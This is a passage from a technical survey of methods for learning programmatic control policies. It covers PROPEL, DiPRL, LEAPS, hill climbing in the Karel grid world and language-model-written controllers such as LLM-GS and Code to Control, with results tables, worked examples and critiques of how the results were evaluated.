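| PROPEL program, from the network | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| PROPEL program, from the PID controller | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |

NDPS crashed exactly as often as its teacher on every track. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, it usually had no competent teacher to copy. For its main results, in the last row, PROPEL avoids this problem by starting from a hand-written PID controller that is very slow but never crashes.

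The last row therefore combines two advantages, the repeated updates and the safe start. In the row above it, PROPEL has only the repeated updates, because it starts from a neural network, as NDPS does. It still beats NDPS by 10 to 23 seconds on the first three tracks, although it also gets more training in the simulator. On the two hardest tracks, it fails as often as the network. So the repeated updates seem to make the programs faster, while success on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 depends on starting from the hand-written controller.

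PROPEL also works with trees. Starting from the same PID controller, it found trees that lapped G-Track in 78 seconds and E-Road in 79, as fast as the network or faster. The trees were also faster than its PID programs on all five tracks, though they crashed more often on the three hardest. On a textbook task, swinging a pendulum upright, the network scored −133, the NDPS program −436 and PROPEL's program −188, where higher is better. PROPEL's tree scored −139, which suggests that much of the program's remaining gap to the network comes from the language it is written in.

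### Editing the previous program

PROPEL performs a projection, which is a search for a program, in every round. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a method that takes less computation because it starts each search from the previous program.

The search visits each expression in the old program and tries to replace it with every expression of the right type up to a fixed depth. Where the program needs a number, for instance, the search won't try a true-or-false test. The old expression is also available as a building block of depth one, so the search can wrap it in something larger. It could turn

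```
0.1 * gap
```

into

```
if distance_ahead < 30 then 0 else 0.1 * gap
```

without having to rediscover `0.1 * gap`. The program that best matches the teacher's actions becomes the new starting point. It then runs in the simulator, and the states it reaches join the data. This lets programs grow well beyond what a single search could cover. In one test, a single search to depth five had to score about as many programs as twenty rounds to depth four.

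On a pendulum task, the method took four rounds to find a short program that copied a neural teacher well enough to swing the pendulum up and balance it. With x1 and x2 for the sine and cosine of the angle and x3 for the speed of rotation, the program is

```
torque = x1 * cos(exp(sign(x3 - 1 + exp(x2)^2)))
```

This looks baffling, but the sign function returns 1 or −1 (leaving aside exactly zero), so the cosine can take only two values. The program is therefore a disguised if-then-else:

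```
if x3 + exp(x2)^2 > 1 then torque = -0.91 * x1 else torque = 0.93 * x1
```

By round 56, the program had grown to 121 symbols. It imitated the network more closely but performed only slightly better. If the goal is a short program, it makes sense to stop once the return levels off, even if the imitation is still improving.

The paper proposes using the search as the projection step in PROPEL in future work. Its experiments used a fixed teacher, so they don't show whether the search would help PROPEL.

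### A teacher with the same structure as the program

Sometimes the program needs memory. To leave a tight parking space, a car has to go forwards and backwards several times, and the right action depends on which way it is going. A *state machine* handles this with a small number of modes, each with its own rule for choosing actions, and conditions for switching between them.

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, synthesised this machine for a car parked between two others:

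```
mode 1: speed 2.4, steering 0.35       (forwards and left)
        if front gap <= 0.31 then go to mode 2
        if x <= -1.13 then go to mode 3

mode 2: speed -2.0, steering -0.09     (backwards and right)
        if rear gap <= 0.33 then go to mode 1

mode 3: speed 1.6, steering -0.35      (forwards and right)
        if heading <= 1.58 then stop
```

The car starts in mode 1 and pulls out to the left until it has almost reached the car in front. It backs up in mode 2 until it has almost reached the car behind, then returns to mode 1. Each cycle moves it a little further out. When its sideways position, x, falls to −1.13, the car is far enough out to leave. Mode 3 then turns it to the right until its heading is 1.58 radians, almost exactly a right angle (1.571) and presumably the direction of the lane. The program doesn't fix the number of cycles, so it can also handle spaces tighter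 than those in training.

A neural network makes a poor teacher for such a machine. Inala and colleagues trained one for comparison, and even in the training spaces it did well only when given the previous observation as well as the current one. It also got out of the spaces without any regular back-and-forth pattern, so there would have been little for a three-mode program to imitate.

The teacher is therefore a set of plans, one for each starting position. A plan might begin "forwards and left for 0.8 seconds, backwards and right for 0.6 seconds". Each plan is *loop-free*, meaning it is a fixed list of segments and durations with no conditions. Its actions come from the same grammar as the state machine's. A plan is much easier to find than a state machine because it only has to work from one starting position and because gradient descent can adjust its speeds, steering angles and durations.

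For each starting position, the method looks for the plan τ with the highest value of

λ × R(τ) + log p(τ | machine)

The first term is the plan's return R times a constant λ, which was 100 in all the experiments. The second is the logarithm of the probability that the current machine would produce the same plan. The machine's constants vary at random during training, so it can produce many plans. The return is zero if the car gets out without a collision and negative otherwise, so many plans can share the best possible return. Among those, the second term favours the ones the current machine is more likely to produce.

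Calculating that probability exactly is infeasible because the machine can produce an unlimited number of plans. The method instead samples some plans from the machine, keeps the ten best, and penalises the new plan for moving away from them.

Next, the method refits the machine to the plans. The segments aren't labelled with modes, so it alternates between two calculations, a technique called *expectation maximisation*. The first estimates the probability that each segment came from each mode. The second adjusts the modes to fit. Each mode's new steering angle is the average of the segments' angles, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose one segment steers at 0.30 and certainly belongs to mode 1, while another steers at 0.45 and belongs to it with probability 0.5. The new angle is (1 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.45) / 1.5 = 0.35. For the switching conditions, the method searches over observations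 and thresholds for a condition that becomes true when the plans change segments.

Training then alternates between the plans and the machine. In an example with two starting positions, the plans had a perfect return of zero from the beginning. The machine's returns were −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

Inala and colleagues also tried to optimise state machines directly, without a teacher. The results were poor even under training conditions, because the search got stuck on mediocre machines. But their teacher-based method has only produced small state machines. All eight of their tasks needed two to four modes, and they warn that the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes.

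### What each method needs

| Method | Teacher | Q-values | Model of the system | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS | fixed network | no | simulator | language and sketch |
| VIPER | fixed network | yes, or action probabilities | simulator | meaningful input variables |
| PROPEL | program plus network, retrained each round | not from the teacher | simulator | language and, for hard tracks, a first controller |
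| State machines | one plan per starting position | no | differentiable equations of motion | grammars and a limit on modes |
| Local search | fixed network | no | simulator | typed language and its constants |

VIPER requires the least work from its user when a good network already exists and there are only a few possible actions. The user doesn't have to design a language, but does have to turn raw images into variables such as the ball's position. The state machines require the most, because their plans rely on equations that predict how the car will move, and those equations must work with gradient descent. If the equations are unknown, Inala and colleagues suggest learning a model from data first, but they did not test this.

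PROPEL's projection step uses only actions, so it doesn't need Q-values. The algorithm that trained its networks for racing does learn a Q-function internally. A different training algorithm could in principle replace it, but the two that Verma and colleagues tried, PPO and TRPO, failed to learn to complete the tracks.

The teacher can also be a person. In *InterPReT* (2026), a user without technical training describes and demonstrates the task, and the system writes a program from the description and fits it to the demonstrations. The program can be any differentiable function, so its constants can be trained the same way as a network's weights. This method can't learn hard thresholds unless the program replaces them with gradual transitions.

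## Can a program be found without a neural teacher?

Copying a neural teacher only works if the teacher can do the task, and on the two hardest racing tracks it usually couldn't. But attempts to find a program without a teacher also went badly in the racing and parking experiments.

Researchers have tried three ways to find programs using reward alone. They have made programs differentiable so that gradient descent can improve them, trained a network to arrange programs in a learned space, and edited programs at random, keeping the improvements. Random editing is the crudest method, but it clearly beat the learned space in the small grid world where both have been tried. Gradient descent works on other kinds of task, and its results depend heavily on what happens when the differentiable version is converted back into an ordinary program.

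### Turning an "if" into a blend

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, smooth out the jumps that keep gradient descent from adjusting a program's thresholds. In their method, "if B then C else E" returns

σ(B) × C + (1 − σ(B)) × E

Here B is a number that is positive when the condition holds, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0.

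For the cruise-control rule "if the distance is below 30 then 0 else 0.4", B = 30 − distance. The blended throttle is practically zero at 20 metres, 0.2 at 30, about 0.29 at 31, and almost 0.4 at 35. Raising the threshold from 30 to 30.1 now lowers the throttle a little at every distance, so gradient descent can use that slope to adjust the threshold.

The method relaxes the program's structure in a similar way. In Qiu and Zhu's grammar, a program is either a single controller or "if B then controller else program", so every program is a chain of tests. At each point in the chain, the program can stop or add another test, and the method gives each option a probability. Suppose stopping has a probability of 0.2 at the start and 0.7 after the first test. The program with no tests then has probability 0.2, the program with one test has 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and longer programs share the remaining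 0.24. The relaxed policy runs all the programs and averages their outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

Training alternates between improving the constants and improving the probabilities, keeping the other fixed each time. Once the reward stops rising, the method selects the more likely option at each point, which here leaves the program with one test. It then trains that program's constants further.

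The grammar makes this search easier. Each test is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the constants determine which sensors the program reads. The only structural choice left is the length of the chain, and a depth limit of six leaves only about six possibilities, which would take about six training runs to try. On three of their four main tasks, Qiu and Zhu's whole procedure took fewer simulator steps than a single run that started from scratch with the final structure already chosen. On the fourth, a maze, the procedure took 8 million steps and the single run took 4 million.

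In that maze, a four-legged simulated robot called Ant has to walk to one of three goals. One of the programs has this form:

```
if test 1 then 95% up + 5% left
else if test 2 then 95% left + 5% right
else 13% down + 87% right
```

Each test weighs six quantities based on the positions of the robot and the goal. When the goal is up and to the right, the program uses the first and last branches, and the robot walks in a curve. "Up" and "left" are neural networks, each trained beforehand to walk in one direction, so a reader can see from the program when the robot will head left but not how it walks. The method needs no teacher for the whole task, but it needs these pretrained skills. With them, its programs ended the four tasks with an average of 3 to 14 percent of the starting distance to the goal remaining. With linear formulas instead, 36 to 95 percent remained.

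Qiu and Zhu also trained programs to imitate neural policies that combined the same skills. The neural policies finished with 11 to 43 percent of the distance remaining, while the programs that imitated them finished with 26 to 67 percent remaining. PROPEL was designed to reduce this loss from copying, and training on reward alone avoids it.

### What goes missing when the blend becomes a program

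Qiu and Zhu found that their extracted programs, after some more training, did as well as the relaxed policies. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, tried the same method on the same kinds of task. Performance often collapsed when they extracted the program, and further training only partly restored it.

One cause is the weight on the programs that extraction throws away. In the example above, the program with one test survives, and 44 percent of the weight disappears. Hu and colleagues show that the return changes by

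m × (Q_keep − Q_del) / (1 − γ)

averaged over the states that the extracted program visits. Here m is the discarded share of the weight, and the two Qs are the average values of what the surviving and deleted parts would do. γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards count for less. With m = 0.44, γ = 0.99 and a gap of only 0.1 in favour of the deleted parts, the return falls by 4.4.

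The other cause is that an ordinary "if" can't produce the intermediate values that a blended one can. At 30 metres, the blended rule sets the throttle to 0.2, but an ordinary rule can only choose 0 or 0.4. If the relaxed policy relies on values in between, no threshold will reproduce its behaviour. Qiu and Zhu's final programs keep the blended "if", whereas Hu and colleagues switched to hard thresholds when they extracted theirs. That may well explain why the two papers disagree.

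DiPRL, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes the structure settle down during training. It measures how undecided the structure is by its entropy

H = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over the possible chain lengths and p is the probability of each. H is zero when one length has all the probability, and about 0.99 in the example. Training maximises the return while keeping H below a target, by means of a penalty whose strength adjusts itself. The penalty starts close to zero, so the policy can try out different structures, and it grows for as long as H stays above the target.

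The target entropy is a tenth of the maximum, or about 0.18 for six lengths. The discarded share m can't exceed 1 − e^(−H), so at the target, extraction can remove at most 16 percent of the weight. In practice, the entropy ended far below the target. Setting the target to zero cut the average score on the DoorKey task from 0.95 to 0.61, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training that settles on a poor structure too early.

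The scores below are averages over three training runs, and higher is better. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the other three tasks, a simulated robot has to jump hurdles, walk through a maze or push an object.

| Task | Relaxed policy | Program extracted from it | After further training | DiPRL program | Neural network |
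|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MountainCar | −173 | −179 | −172 | −111 | −99 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |
| Pusher2D | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 | −87 |

DiPRL's programs beat the older method's final programs in every row. But three runs is a small number, and some averages are very uncertain. For example, the −444 average for the hurdles has a standard deviation of 916.

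The theory also doesn't fully explain the results on the hurdle task. The older method's structure was almost fully decided before extraction, with an entropy of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score still fell by about 1,100 points. The hard thresholds probably caused the drop, since deleted branches can't account for it. But DiPRL's penalty acts only on the structure, so it isn't clear why DiPRL did so well on this task.

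A neural teacher can still help on some tasks. Hu and colleagues also ran VIPER with the neural network as its teacher, and its trees scored −97 on MountainCar, better than DiPRL. On DoorKey, though, the trees scored only 0.55, even though the teacher scored 0.97. On the hurdles and in the maze, the network failed and VIPER's trees did even worse.

The programs can be very short. This one balances the pole on its cart for the full 500 steps:

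```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*speed - 6.6*angle - 2.3*spin > 0
then push left else push right
```

The angle has the largest constant, so the program mostly pushes in the direction the pole leans. Finding its structure took almost no search, since a single test is enough.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, evolved programs directly instead of extracting them from a network, which avoids the loss at extraction. They rebuilt an artificial world from the early 1990s in which a population of agents eats plants, hides in trees from carnivores, and reproduces. Some populations used single-layer networks as policies, and others used a list of two rules, blended with sigmoids much as above. Both kinds of agent inherited their policies with mutations and also learned during their lives. Each kind got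 4,000 trials, and a trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

The populations with rules lasted 1,277 steps on average and those with networks 1,075, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Rules that learned without inheriting anything lasted 1,149 steps, which also beat the full neural version. The networks were a weak baseline, though, since those that evolved but did not learn lasted 837 steps, fewer than agents that moved at random (864). The winner is also only loosely a program. Each rule weighs 28 inputs and both rules always contribute to the action, so the list works more like a small network with an unusual layout. The trials did not test how well it would do with hard rules.

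### Karel, a language with loops

DiPRL's grammar has no loops, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may need them. Most research on programs with loops uses Karel, a robot on a grid that began as a way to teach programming. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It can sense whether the squares in front, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether its own square holds a marker. The version that researchers use has "if", "while" and "repeat", but no variables. Here is a complete Karel program:

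```
while no marker here:
    put down a marker
    move
    move
    while marker here:
        turn right
        move
```

In a task called Seeder, a robot has to put one marker on every square of an empty 8 × 8 grid. One program has the robot put down a marker, move two squares forward, and then keep turning right and taking a step for as long as it stands on a marked square. This program earned a perfect score of 1.0, which is far from obvious from reading it.

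The program has no variables, but it has a kind of memory, because the robot's next action depends on which line it has reached. Blending would be awkward here because the perceptions are all yes or no, the only numbers are the counts in "repeat" loops, and replacing "turn right" with "turn left" can change everything the robot does afterwards.

### LEAPS: searching a learned map of programs

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) try to represent such programs in a smooth space. Their system, LEAPS, starts with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a program into a list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the program from that list. If training goes well, each point in the space of lists corresponds to a program, and a search can move from point to point. They generated 50,000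 random programs without reference to any task and trained the autoencoder on 35,000 of them.

LEAPS learns an embedding space by reconstructing program text, and adds two losses that depend on behaviour. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" do the same thing, so they should lie close together in that space. Text reconstruction alone wouldn't reliably achieve this because the programs look different.

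For one of them, the original program and the rebuilt one run from the same starting states, and the score is the fraction of the run before they first differ. If the original does "move, move, turn left, move" and the rebuilt one does "move, move, turn right, move", the score is 2/4. The final moves match but don't count because they come after the first difference. Gradients can't be computed through the running of a program, so this loss relies on reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The other loss supplies a gradient directly. It trains a third network to predict the program's actions from its list of numbers and the current state, which pushes the encoder to store information about behaviour. LEAPS never uses this third network to solve a task.

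For each new task, LEAPS searches the map with the cross-entropy method. It samples a batch of points, decodes each into a program, and runs the programs to measure their rewards. It then centres the next batch on the average of the best points. The same map works for every task in Karel, so it needs to be trained only once.

The random programs averaged about 18 symbols and never exceeded 44, which limits what the decoder learns to write. HPRL, a hierarchical successor by Liu and colleagues, composes programs from the map to get beyond that range. In *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, Lin, Lee and colleagues address long, repetitive tasks, where they find that earlier programmatic policies struggle. Their framework switches between whole programs, treating each as an option, or a skill that runs for many steps. This resembles the state machine for parking, but with an entire program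 in each mode.

### Editing programs at random

These methods all assume that the learned latent space is easier to search than the programs themselves. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) tested that assumption in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, using one of the simplest search methods available.

They represent each program as a syntax tree, in which a "while" loop, for instance, has one branch for its condition and another for its body. A mutation picks a random node, deletes one of the branches below it and grows a new branch from the grammar. In the Seeder program above, it might delete "turn right, move" and leave

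```
while marker here: ?
```

The search generates the replacement at random, using fixed probabilities. A new statement becomes two statements in a row half the time, a single action 20 percent of the time and a "while" loop 15 percent of the time. The rest are forms of "if" and "repeat". If the new program is too large (more than 45 symbols, for example), the search discards it and tries again.

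Hill climbing scores 250 such mutations and moves to the best one if it beats the current program. If none does, the climb ends and a new one starts from a random program. The search can't move to a lower-scoring program, and it uses nothing from one climb in the next.

On the six easier Karel tasks, hill climbing had a perfect average score, and so did HPRL. These are the average scores on the four harder ones, where 1 is perfect:

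| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search on the map | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The figures for LEAPS and HPRL come from the papers that introduced the methods and tasks. Carvalho and colleagues added the beam search, which uses the same sort of map as LEAPS but keeps the 16 best points separate instead of averaging them. It raised the score on Seeder from 0.51 to 1.00, so LEAPS's low score was partly due to its search method. Averaging is risky because the point midway between two good programs may decode into a bad one.

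On DoorKey and Snake, however, a better search of the map helped little or not at all. The Karel version of DoorKey gives half a point for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another half for reaching the goal beyond it. Every method that used the map scored 0.50, opening the door but not reaching the goal.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, published the same year, describes direct search as the state of the art in Karel and starts its own search from programs written by a language model. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* has reopened a separate dispute over whether Karel programs handle larger grids better than neural networks do.

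### How often does a climb get stuck?

Carvalho and colleagues compared the two spaces by running the same hill climbing in both. They started 10,000 climbs from random points in each space and recorded the share that reached a given score. On all ten tasks, climbs among programs were at least as likely to reach a good score as climbs on the map, and often much more likely.

Even among programs, most climbs on DoorKey got stuck and few scored above 0.5, but a climb takes so little compute that a search can restart many times. On the map, none of the 10,000 climbs scored above 0.5.

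The map does contain better programs for this task, but a search that starts from a random point doesn't find them. Carvalho and colleagues encoded a program that scored 0.94, and the decoder turned the result into a different program, which scored −0.5. A climb from that point, with 1,000 neighbours at each step, reached a program that scored 0.72.

The starting programs don't explain the difference either. Carvalho and colleagues began each search with programs sampled using the other's method, and the results hardly changed.

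Carvalho and colleagues also compared how much behaviour changes after random edits to a program and after small steps on LEAPS's map, which was trained for smoothness. They measured the fraction of a run before two programs first differ, and the two spaces scored about the same. Very small steps on the map did keep behaviour more similar, but partly because they often led back to the identical program. The training had mostly reproduced a property that the grammar already had. The search depends on how the reward changes from one neighbour to the next, and LEAPS builds its map without using the reward for any task.

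The map is also weaker when the rules change. Direct search's lead over it widened in a harsher version of Karel, where any invalid move ends the run. Carvalho and colleagues suspect this is because the map was trained on behaviour under the old rules, whereas the grammar required no training.

A learned map could still beat searching the grammar directly if it left out most of the useless programs or placed programs with similar rewards together. But a new method of this kind now has to beat hill climbing, and the early ones were introduced without that comparison.

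### How much practice each search needs

The methods use the simulator in very different amounts, and the papers count that use in different units.

| Method | Use of the simulator | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Zhu | 0.3 to 8 million steps per task | simulated robots |
| DiPRL | 0.25 to 6 million steps per task | textbook tasks and simulated robots |
| LEAPS | at least 500,000 runs to learn the map, then a search for each task | Karel |
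| Hill climbing | up to 1 million program evaluations per task | Karel |

Qiu and Zhu's figures exclude the training of the ready-made skills. The 500,000 figure for LEAPS comes from running each of 50,000 random programs ten times, and training also requires running the rebuilt programs.

Hill climbing needs far more simulation steps than the other methods. Each program's score is an average over 16 starting positions, so a million evaluations could mean 16 million runs. If each run lasted only 20 actions, that would be 320 million steps, and Karel allows up to 10,000 actions per run. The method is wasteful because it reduces each program's runs to one number and discards the rest, while a policy gradient uses information from every step.

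In Karel this hardly matters, because the simulator is fast. Editing a program takes about 2 milliseconds, against 29 for decoding a neighbour on the map, so direct search also saves running time that a count of evaluations doesn't show. A run takes far longer for a racing car or a walking robot, and each new program structure needs its constants tuned before its score is informative. Gradient descent on a blended program seems the better choice for those tasks, provided that the extracted program still performs well.

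The published scores for hill climbing and DiPRL can't be compared directly. Both methods were tested on a task named DoorKey, where hill climbing scored 0.84 and DiPRL scored 0.95, but the tasks are different. Karel's DoorKey, used for hill climbing, gives half the reward for the first stage, which is where the searches get stuck, while DiPRL's version gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal.

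## What changes when a language model writes the controller?

Hill climbing in Karel may score a million programs before it finds a good one, because its edits are random and don't depend on the task. Given the task description, a person or a language model (a large neural network trained on text and code) would write better candidate programs.

The language model in effect supplies a *prior*, a probability for each program before anyone has run it. A grammar with fixed probabilities also supplies a prior, but it is the same for every task. The language model's prior depends on the task description and favours programs like those people have written for similar jobs. If a user asks for a cruise control, the model will probably write something close to a PID controller, since its training text likely contains many of them.

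Using a language model to write the controller weakens the case for a hand-made DSL. Designers kept their languages small because a random search through a large one, such as Python, produces almost only meaningless programs. A language model rarely writes Python that fails to run, so the designer can replace the grammar with a description in English. The search becomes a loop in which the model writes a program, a simulator runs it, and the model revises it based on the result.

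*Code as Policies* (2022), from Google's robotics group, describes an early system in which a language model writes robot controllers. The prompt contains several example commands, each followed by the code that carries it out, and the model writes code for a new command in the same style. That code calls existing functions that detect objects or move the robot. If it calls a function that doesn't exist, the model writes that function as well. The programs can contain feedback loops, but the method uses no reward signal and doesn't learn from failed attempts.

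When a language model writes the controller, much of the difficulty lies in the functions the code calls. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, names physical grounding as the central bottleneck for robots controlled this way. Code consists of discrete symbols, but a robot's motion is continuous and partly random, and it depends on calibration and contact. A model can easily write `pick_up(cup)`, but that line doesn't specify how hard the gripper should squeeze.

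### Better starting points in Karel

*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* adds a language model to the hill climbing of Carvalho and colleagues. The method, LLM-GS, used the April 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo. Its prompt describes the map, the robot's starting position and the goal, lists the available actions, and forbids anything Karel lacks, such as variables.

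GPT-4-turbo had presumably seen far more Python than Karel, so it writes restricted Python, which a converter turns into Karel. It also writes its own Karel translation in case the converter fails. On the Snake task, 99 percent of the programs written this way were valid, compared with 30 percent of those written directly in Karel. The difference was smaller on most tasks, and on Seeder, writing directly in Karel produced more valid programs.

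On the harder tasks, the model's programs were only a starting point. The best ones scored 0.63 on DoorKey and 0.09 on Snake, on average, where 1 is perfect. LLM-GS then improves them by hill climbing, with a number of random edits per step, k, that grows as the search goes on:

log₂ k = (1 − r) × log₂ 32 + r × log₂ 2048

Here r rises from 0 to 1 as the search uses up its budget of a million program evaluations. When r is 0.5, log₂ k is (5 + 11) / 2 = 8, so the search tries 256 edits per step. If the first program is nearly right, a few edits may be enough to fix it. Otherwise, the search tries more edits per step as r rises.

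LLM-GS solved DoorKey after about 500,000 program evaluations, while plain hill climbing and the methods that search a learned map had not solved it after a million. The other methods tend to get stuck once the robot has opened the door. In the paper's example, GPT-4-turbo's program already had one part for each stage of the task but navigated badly, and random edits fixed the navigation. The search still takes a lot of computation, about 16 million runs, because each evaluation runs the program from 32 starting states.

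The gain seems to come from the language model, since the same search did much worse when it started from random programs on the two tasks used for this comparison. The paper rules out the possibility that GPT-4-turbo memorised Karel solutions during training by checking the model's release date against the availability of perfect Karel programs, and by probing the model itself. LLM-GS also beat plain hill climbing on two newly invented tasks, which the paper added to test whether a user who doesn't know Karel could get a good program just by describing the task.

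GPT-4-turbo was much less useful for revising programs. In a separate test on DoorKey, it wrote 32 new programs in each of five rounds. In some versions of the test, it also received the rewards or a record of what the robot had done. The scores stopped improving after about two rounds.

*InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) reuses pieces of a language model's programs to build new ones. The researchers expect few of the original programs to solve the task, so they cut each one into every piece that the grammar recognises. For example, "if b then c1 c2" yields the whole program, the condition b, the actions c1 and c2, and the sequence "c1 c2". They then test the pieces that can choose actions by running them on the same few hundred states, and keep only one from each group that chooses the same actions in all of them.

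When hill climbing replaces part of a program, it uses a piece written by the language model 60 percent of the time and a random expression from the grammar the other 40 percent. The random expressions let the search reach any program the grammar allows, including those that need something the language model never wrote. In Karel and the strategy game MicroRTS, this search needed fewer program evaluations than versions that had no such pieces or learned them from experience. The method calls the language model only before the search starts, so it needs few calls.

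### Code to Control: write, play, revise

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, drop the special language. For six Atari games and Flappy Bird, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a complete controller in Python, including its constants. The controller plays one episode, and the model then revises the code based on the score and what happened during play. This continues for 20 episodes, and the method returns the highest-scoring program.

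In Pong, an early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stayed still whenever it was within 8 pixels of it. The recording showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. After the revision, the controller was essentially this:

```
target = ball_y + 5 * ball_speed_y
if paddle_y < target - 4 then move down
else if paddle_y > target + 4 then move up
else stay
```

Heights are in pixels from the top of the screen. Suppose the ball is at 100 and falling by 3 pixels per time step, while the paddle is at 96. The gap is 4 pixels, so the old controller keeps the paddle still. The new one aims for 100 + 5 × 3 = 115 and moves the paddle down at once. The score, points won minus points lost, went from −8 to +18 in the next episode.

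The revision changed both the target and the tolerance, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a strong hint. The prompt for every game tells it to anticipate, explains that a policy acting on where things are now will act too late, and suggests using velocities. The model applied this advice correctly to Pong, but it didn't discover the idea independently. It may well have seen Pong programs in its training text too.

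Ahmed and colleagues compare Code to Control with two other uses of a language model. In ReAct, the model itself chooses every action. In WorldCoder, the model writes a program that predicts what the game will do next, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. Code to Control beat both on all six games. They also trained a neural network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After 100,000 steps of play, the network did worse than Code to Control on all six games. After 20 million steps, the network was ahead on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still behind on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

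| Policy | Pong score | Time to choose an action |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | +18 | 11.4 microseconds |
| PPO network, 20 million steps | above +18 | 76.5 microseconds |
| WorldCoder | −19 | 46 milliseconds |
| ReAct | −17 | 1.29 seconds |

Finding the Pong program took seven calls to the language model and 25,312 steps of play. The program is nearly seven times as fast as the network, but that hardly matters in the game, because a frame lasts almost 17 milliseconds at 60 frames a second and both are easily fast enough. The planner and the language model are too slow to act on every frame. The program's speed advantage over a network would matter more on a very small chip.

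### How far to trust the Atari scores

Each score in that comparison is the median of three runs per game, with each run represented by its best episode out of 20. Picking the best episode favours lucky ones. A program that scores 5 or 15 with equal probability averages 10, but its best score over 20 episodes is almost certain to be 15. Replaying the chosen program in fresh episodes would remove this bias. The median of only three runs also gives little information about how often the method fails.

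The programs also have the advantage of receiving a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, which a separate tool extracts from the screen, so they never have to learn to recognise a ball. The 11.4 microseconds is the time taken to run the program on an observation and probably excludes the time taken to extract the objects.

It is also unclear how much the revisions help. Of the 360 episodes, 72 percent scored below the best so far in their run, and 28 percent scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. The median run found its best program in episode 5. No program crashed or took an invalid action, but many revisions made play worse. The method always revises the latest program, even after a bad change, whereas hill climbing never accepts a worse one.

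If chance alone determined the order of 20 different scores, the nth would be the best so far with probability 1/n. The expected number of new bests would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, so on average 82 percent of the episodes would fall below the best so far. The observed 72 percent is not far from that, and tied scores could explain part of the difference. Some revisions clearly helped, as in Pong. But Ahmed and colleagues didn't compare revision with asking for 20 fresh programs, so a good part of the gain could come from having 20 tries.

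### Leaving the numbers to a search

For simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, Code to Control divides the work differently. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a list of terms, φ(o, t), which are computed from the observation o and the step number t. A separate search finds the constants W that turn these terms into motor commands:

π(o, t) = clip(W · φ(o, t))

W has one row for each motor and one column for each term, and "clip" cuts off any command that exceeds the motor's limits. Suppose one motor's row is (0.5, −1.2), and its two terms, forward speed and body tilt, are currently 0.4 and −1. The sum is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 1 = 1.4. If the motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, it receives 1. (In practice, the method first rescales the terms, so that an equal change to any constant has a similar effect.)

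For half-cheetah, the running robot from the VIPER experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 14 terms. They include the body's height and tilt, the combined joint angles of each leg, the forward speed and two regular rhythms. The robot has six motors, so W has 6 × 14 = 84 constants. The search runs the robot with all of them nudged in a random direction, runs it again with the opposite nudge, and moves W towards whichever did better. The method repeats this search for six separately written lists of terms and keeps the best controller. The language model never revises a list after seeing its score.

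These are some of the results, with returns as medians over several runs. The last column gives the distance that the robot covered:

| Task | Code to Control | WorldCoder | Planner with the true simulator | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | 893 | 212.6 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | −19 | 318 | 12.8 m |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 8 | 229 | 1.5 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 9 | 335 | 3.1 m |
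| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 1,861 | −0.4 m |

The half-cheetah controller performed impressively, running at 4.25 metres per second with a return close to the 4,014 of VIPER's 9,757-node tree, though the two experiments may have used different versions of the task. The last three robots in the table also earn a reward at every step for staying upright. Hopper and Walker2d barely moved in 1,000 steps, and Humanoid ended slightly behind its starting point, so their returns come mostly from this reward.

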